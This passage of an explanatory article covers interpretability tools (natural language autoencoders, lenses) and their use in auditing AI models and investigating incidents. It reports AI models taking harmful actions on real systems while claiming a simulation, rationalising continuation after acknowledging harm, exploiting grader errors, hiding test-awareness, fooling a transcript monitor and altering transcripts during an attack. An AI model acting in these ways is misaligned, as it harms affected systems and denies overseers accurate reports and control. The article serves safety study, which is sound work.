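In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributed to an output. The graph showed that the model drew on both numbers but relied more on its own answer.

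The explanations also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy and hadn't planned to deceive the user. The graph supports their account of where 491 came from, but it doesn't establish whether the model intended to deceive.

The audit also looked for signs that the model suspected it was being tested without saying so. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, NLAs found such signs in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, although the model never wrote down this suspicion. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and under 1% in real conversations.

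Researchers can't directly observe whether a model suspects it is being tested, so they changed conditions that should affect its suspicion. Steering the model towards or away from test-related hidden states moved the NLA measure in the expected direction. More realistic prompts lowered the measure or left it about the same. But the percentages depend on the procedure, which counts a transcript if the explanation for any of 50 randomly chosen tokens indicates suspicion. If each explanation had a 0.4% chance of wrongly indicating suspicion, about 18% of transcripts would be counted. The measured rate in real conversations is low, so errors are probably less common than that there, but they could be more frequent on exam questions, which look more like tests.

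An engineer can also use the reconstructor to test a suspected cause. In the odd-number test, the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and reconstructed the hidden state from both versions. When they used the difference between the two reconstructions as a steering vector at a single prompt token, the model gave odd numbers more often than with a random vector. A similar edit to a planned rhyme worked only about half the time.

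The closest thing to a success rate comes from a controlled test. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known errors in the system that graded its answers, and an AI agent had to discover this motive. Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA succeeded in 12–15% of runs, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools. The layer also mattered, since the output of an NLA trained on a later layer never mentioned the motive itself.

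### Why a readable explanation can be false

NLA explanations often include details that aren't in the text. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, their claims about general topics were right about 64% of the time, and their claims about specific details such as quotations and numbers only 24% of the time. An engineer can check these claims against the prompt, but can't check claims about the model's reasoning that way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes and trust a claim more if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens.

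The training objective explains part of the problem. Suppose the verbalizer always writes "insurance policy" when the text is about a warranty, and the reconstructor has learned to turn "insurance policy" into the hidden state for a warranty. The reconstruction would be excellent even though the explanation was false. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) argues that an explanation can identify a hidden state without describing it. It cites an independent version of the method by Chalnev. That version's explanations were enough to pick the right hidden state out of 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were still better at classifying the same hidden states.

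The two halves could also develop a private code. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that this consistently happened in an artificial setting where the researchers knew the true content of each hidden state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for codes in their Claude NLAs by paraphrasing the explanations, reordering them and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, which is good evidence against a code hidden in the exact wording. But the test wouldn't detect the insurance error, because "insurance policy" is just as false in French.

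Other errors may come from the verbalizer's habits as a language model, one of several causes that *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) lists. It might mention a section 7.4 just because warranties often have one. The initial training could encourage such guesses. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes how both halves of the autoencoder first learn from Claude's summaries of the preceding text. Claude wrote those summaries without seeing the hidden states, so they record what a reader would expect a model to represent.

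### Lenses on large models

A lens gives a simpler result, a ranked list of words for each hidden state. A trained lens adds a step to the logit lens by first translating the hidden state h into Lh + b. It then computes softmax(W_U·norm(Lh + b)), and developers train L and b so that this output matches the model's final prediction. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2026, instead uses the average effect of a small change in the hidden state on the output.

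The choice of lens matters for debugging because a trained lens can skip intermediate steps. If layer 20 mainly represents hard water and the model then writes "covered", a trained lens might show "covered" at layer 20, while a Jacobian lens might show "water".

Fireworks AI, a company that hosts open models, applied the Jacobian lens to Kimi K3. Fitting the lens on 14 short passages took about 592 GPU-hours. In one test, the model copied a sentence about a painting twice, once when told to concentrate on a sum and once when told to concentrate on citrus fruit, and its output was identical both times. The lens showed number words at nine of ten token positions in the first case and fruit words at eight of ten in the second, with no overlap between the two sets of words.

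That comparison is well designed, but the broader results are less convincing. Fireworks prepared two word lists for each of ten prompts and counted a list as found if any of its words reached the top ten at any sampled position and layer. All 20 lists were found in Kimi, but Fireworks had chosen them using Kimi's readouts. In the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B, which wasn't used to choose the lists, 19 were found. Fireworks doesn't report how often unrelated lists would have been found.

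The lens also reads only single tokens, so it couldn't find "21" or "42" in Qwen, which splits each of these numbers into two tokens. An engineer looking for "7.4" might have to look for "7" alone, which could mean many things.

*Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia et al., August 2026) presented OmniLens, a way to train lenses with fewer parameters. On Llama-3.3-70B, an ordinary translation matrix has 8,192² (67 million) entries. OmniLens writes it as L = I + (α/r)BA, where I leaves the hidden state unchanged, α is a fixed scale, and B and A are narrow matrices of width r. With r = 64, B and A together have about one million entries, 98.4% fewer than the ordinary matrix.

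OmniLens also saves memory by comparing the lens with the model on only the most likely next tokens. On the small GPT-2 model, using 256 tokens reduced peak training memory from 16.3 to 4.7 GB, though the lens matched the model's predictions slightly less well. These savings made it practical to train 482 lenses for Llama-3.3-70B. Using all of them on a token would still take about seven times as much computation as the forward pass, so they are better suited to investigating a few flagged requests.

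Pettyjohn and colleagues warn that lenses don't establish causes. In their tests, the places where a behaviour was most visible weren't always the best places to change it. Similarly, good probes made poor steering vectors in earlier tests.

### Anthropic's investigation of its own incidents

Anthropic's September assessment used internal evidence as part of a larger investigation. It covered four incidents, all in security exercises where a configuration error had left internet access open. In the most serious one, Claude Mythos 5 took harmful actions against real systems while writing that everything around it was simulated. Anthropic accepted that explanation in July, but later investigated whether the claim matched the evidence and the model's internal state.

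| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Show each tool result to a fresh copy of the model | The copies judged 79% of results to be real; the original reasoning clearly did so for about 1% |
| Add evidence of a real system before a key decision | Statements that it might be real rose from 11% to 88%, but about 45% of runs still continued |
| State plainly that the system is real | No run continued by the original route |
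| Template lens | Words of uncertainty scored high at 11.6% of tokens that described a simulation, compared with 8.2% in a control |
| NLA | Explanations suggested a real system at 44 of the 234 actions where the model referred to a simulation |

The template lens measures how closely a hidden state resembles the average hidden state before a given word. Anthropic treats agreement between this lens and an NLA as meaningful evidence, because each can mislead on its own. Even so, it considers the results inconclusive by themselves and thinks they only weakly suggest that the model's statements didn't match its internal state.

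That caution seems right. The systems were real, so an explanation that mentions a real web page may describe the page's content rather than an unspoken belief. Anthropic reports no control for the NLA figure, so it isn't clear how often such explanations would appear anyway.

Another model in the incidents often said it wouldn't act against a real target, then gave a reason to continue. Anthropic did compare these answers with ones where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. The NLAs repeatedly described rationalisation in 10 of the 210 answers where it continued, and showed no reliable sign of it in those where it stopped. This is a better test, but ten answers are very few.

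The replays were more conclusive than the internal evidence. They showed that the model's earlier context biased how it read new evidence, and that it often continued even after acknowledging possible harm. They didn't establish whether the model "knew" the truth. Anthropic found no single root cause in training, but a version of Mythos 5 with more training on when to stop showed less biased reasoning. Anthropic now thinks that leaving out some of that training probably contributed to the problem.

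The saved transcripts also revealed a weakness in one of Anthropic's offline monitors, a language model that reads transcripts. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted Mythos 5's written claims that the situation was a simulation. When the researchers removed Mythos 5's reasoning and left only the actions, user messages and tool results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

Long retention matters because problems can surface late. In August, Anthropic found the fourth incident, which had happened in January. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) shows that the company's in-depth analysis was still under way on 31 August, a month after it disclosed the first three incidents.

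### The Hugging Face investigation

Investigators of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face seem to have had no evidence from the models' internals. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI working out what its agents had done. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that the investigators relied on about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. Henry also found that neither METR's 91-page report nor OpenAI's 51-page report uses the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic".

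OpenAI could have examined the model's internals without reporting it, so the missing words don't prove that nobody did. But Henry also quotes METR's statement that it couldn't query the main model involved and that, according to OpenAI, OpenAI's own researchers couldn't either. If so, the investigators couldn't resample from the transcripts or apply an NLA to them, even with complete transcripts.

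The transcripts weren't fully reliable. The agents had researched how to alter them, and METR found small successful alterations in about 7% of those it evaluated. Replaying an altered transcript through the model would produce different hidden states from those in the original run. Probe scores recorded during the run and stored where the agents couldn't reach them would not have changed. If someone had also kept the model, investigators could have compared those scores with scores from a replay to find altered passages.
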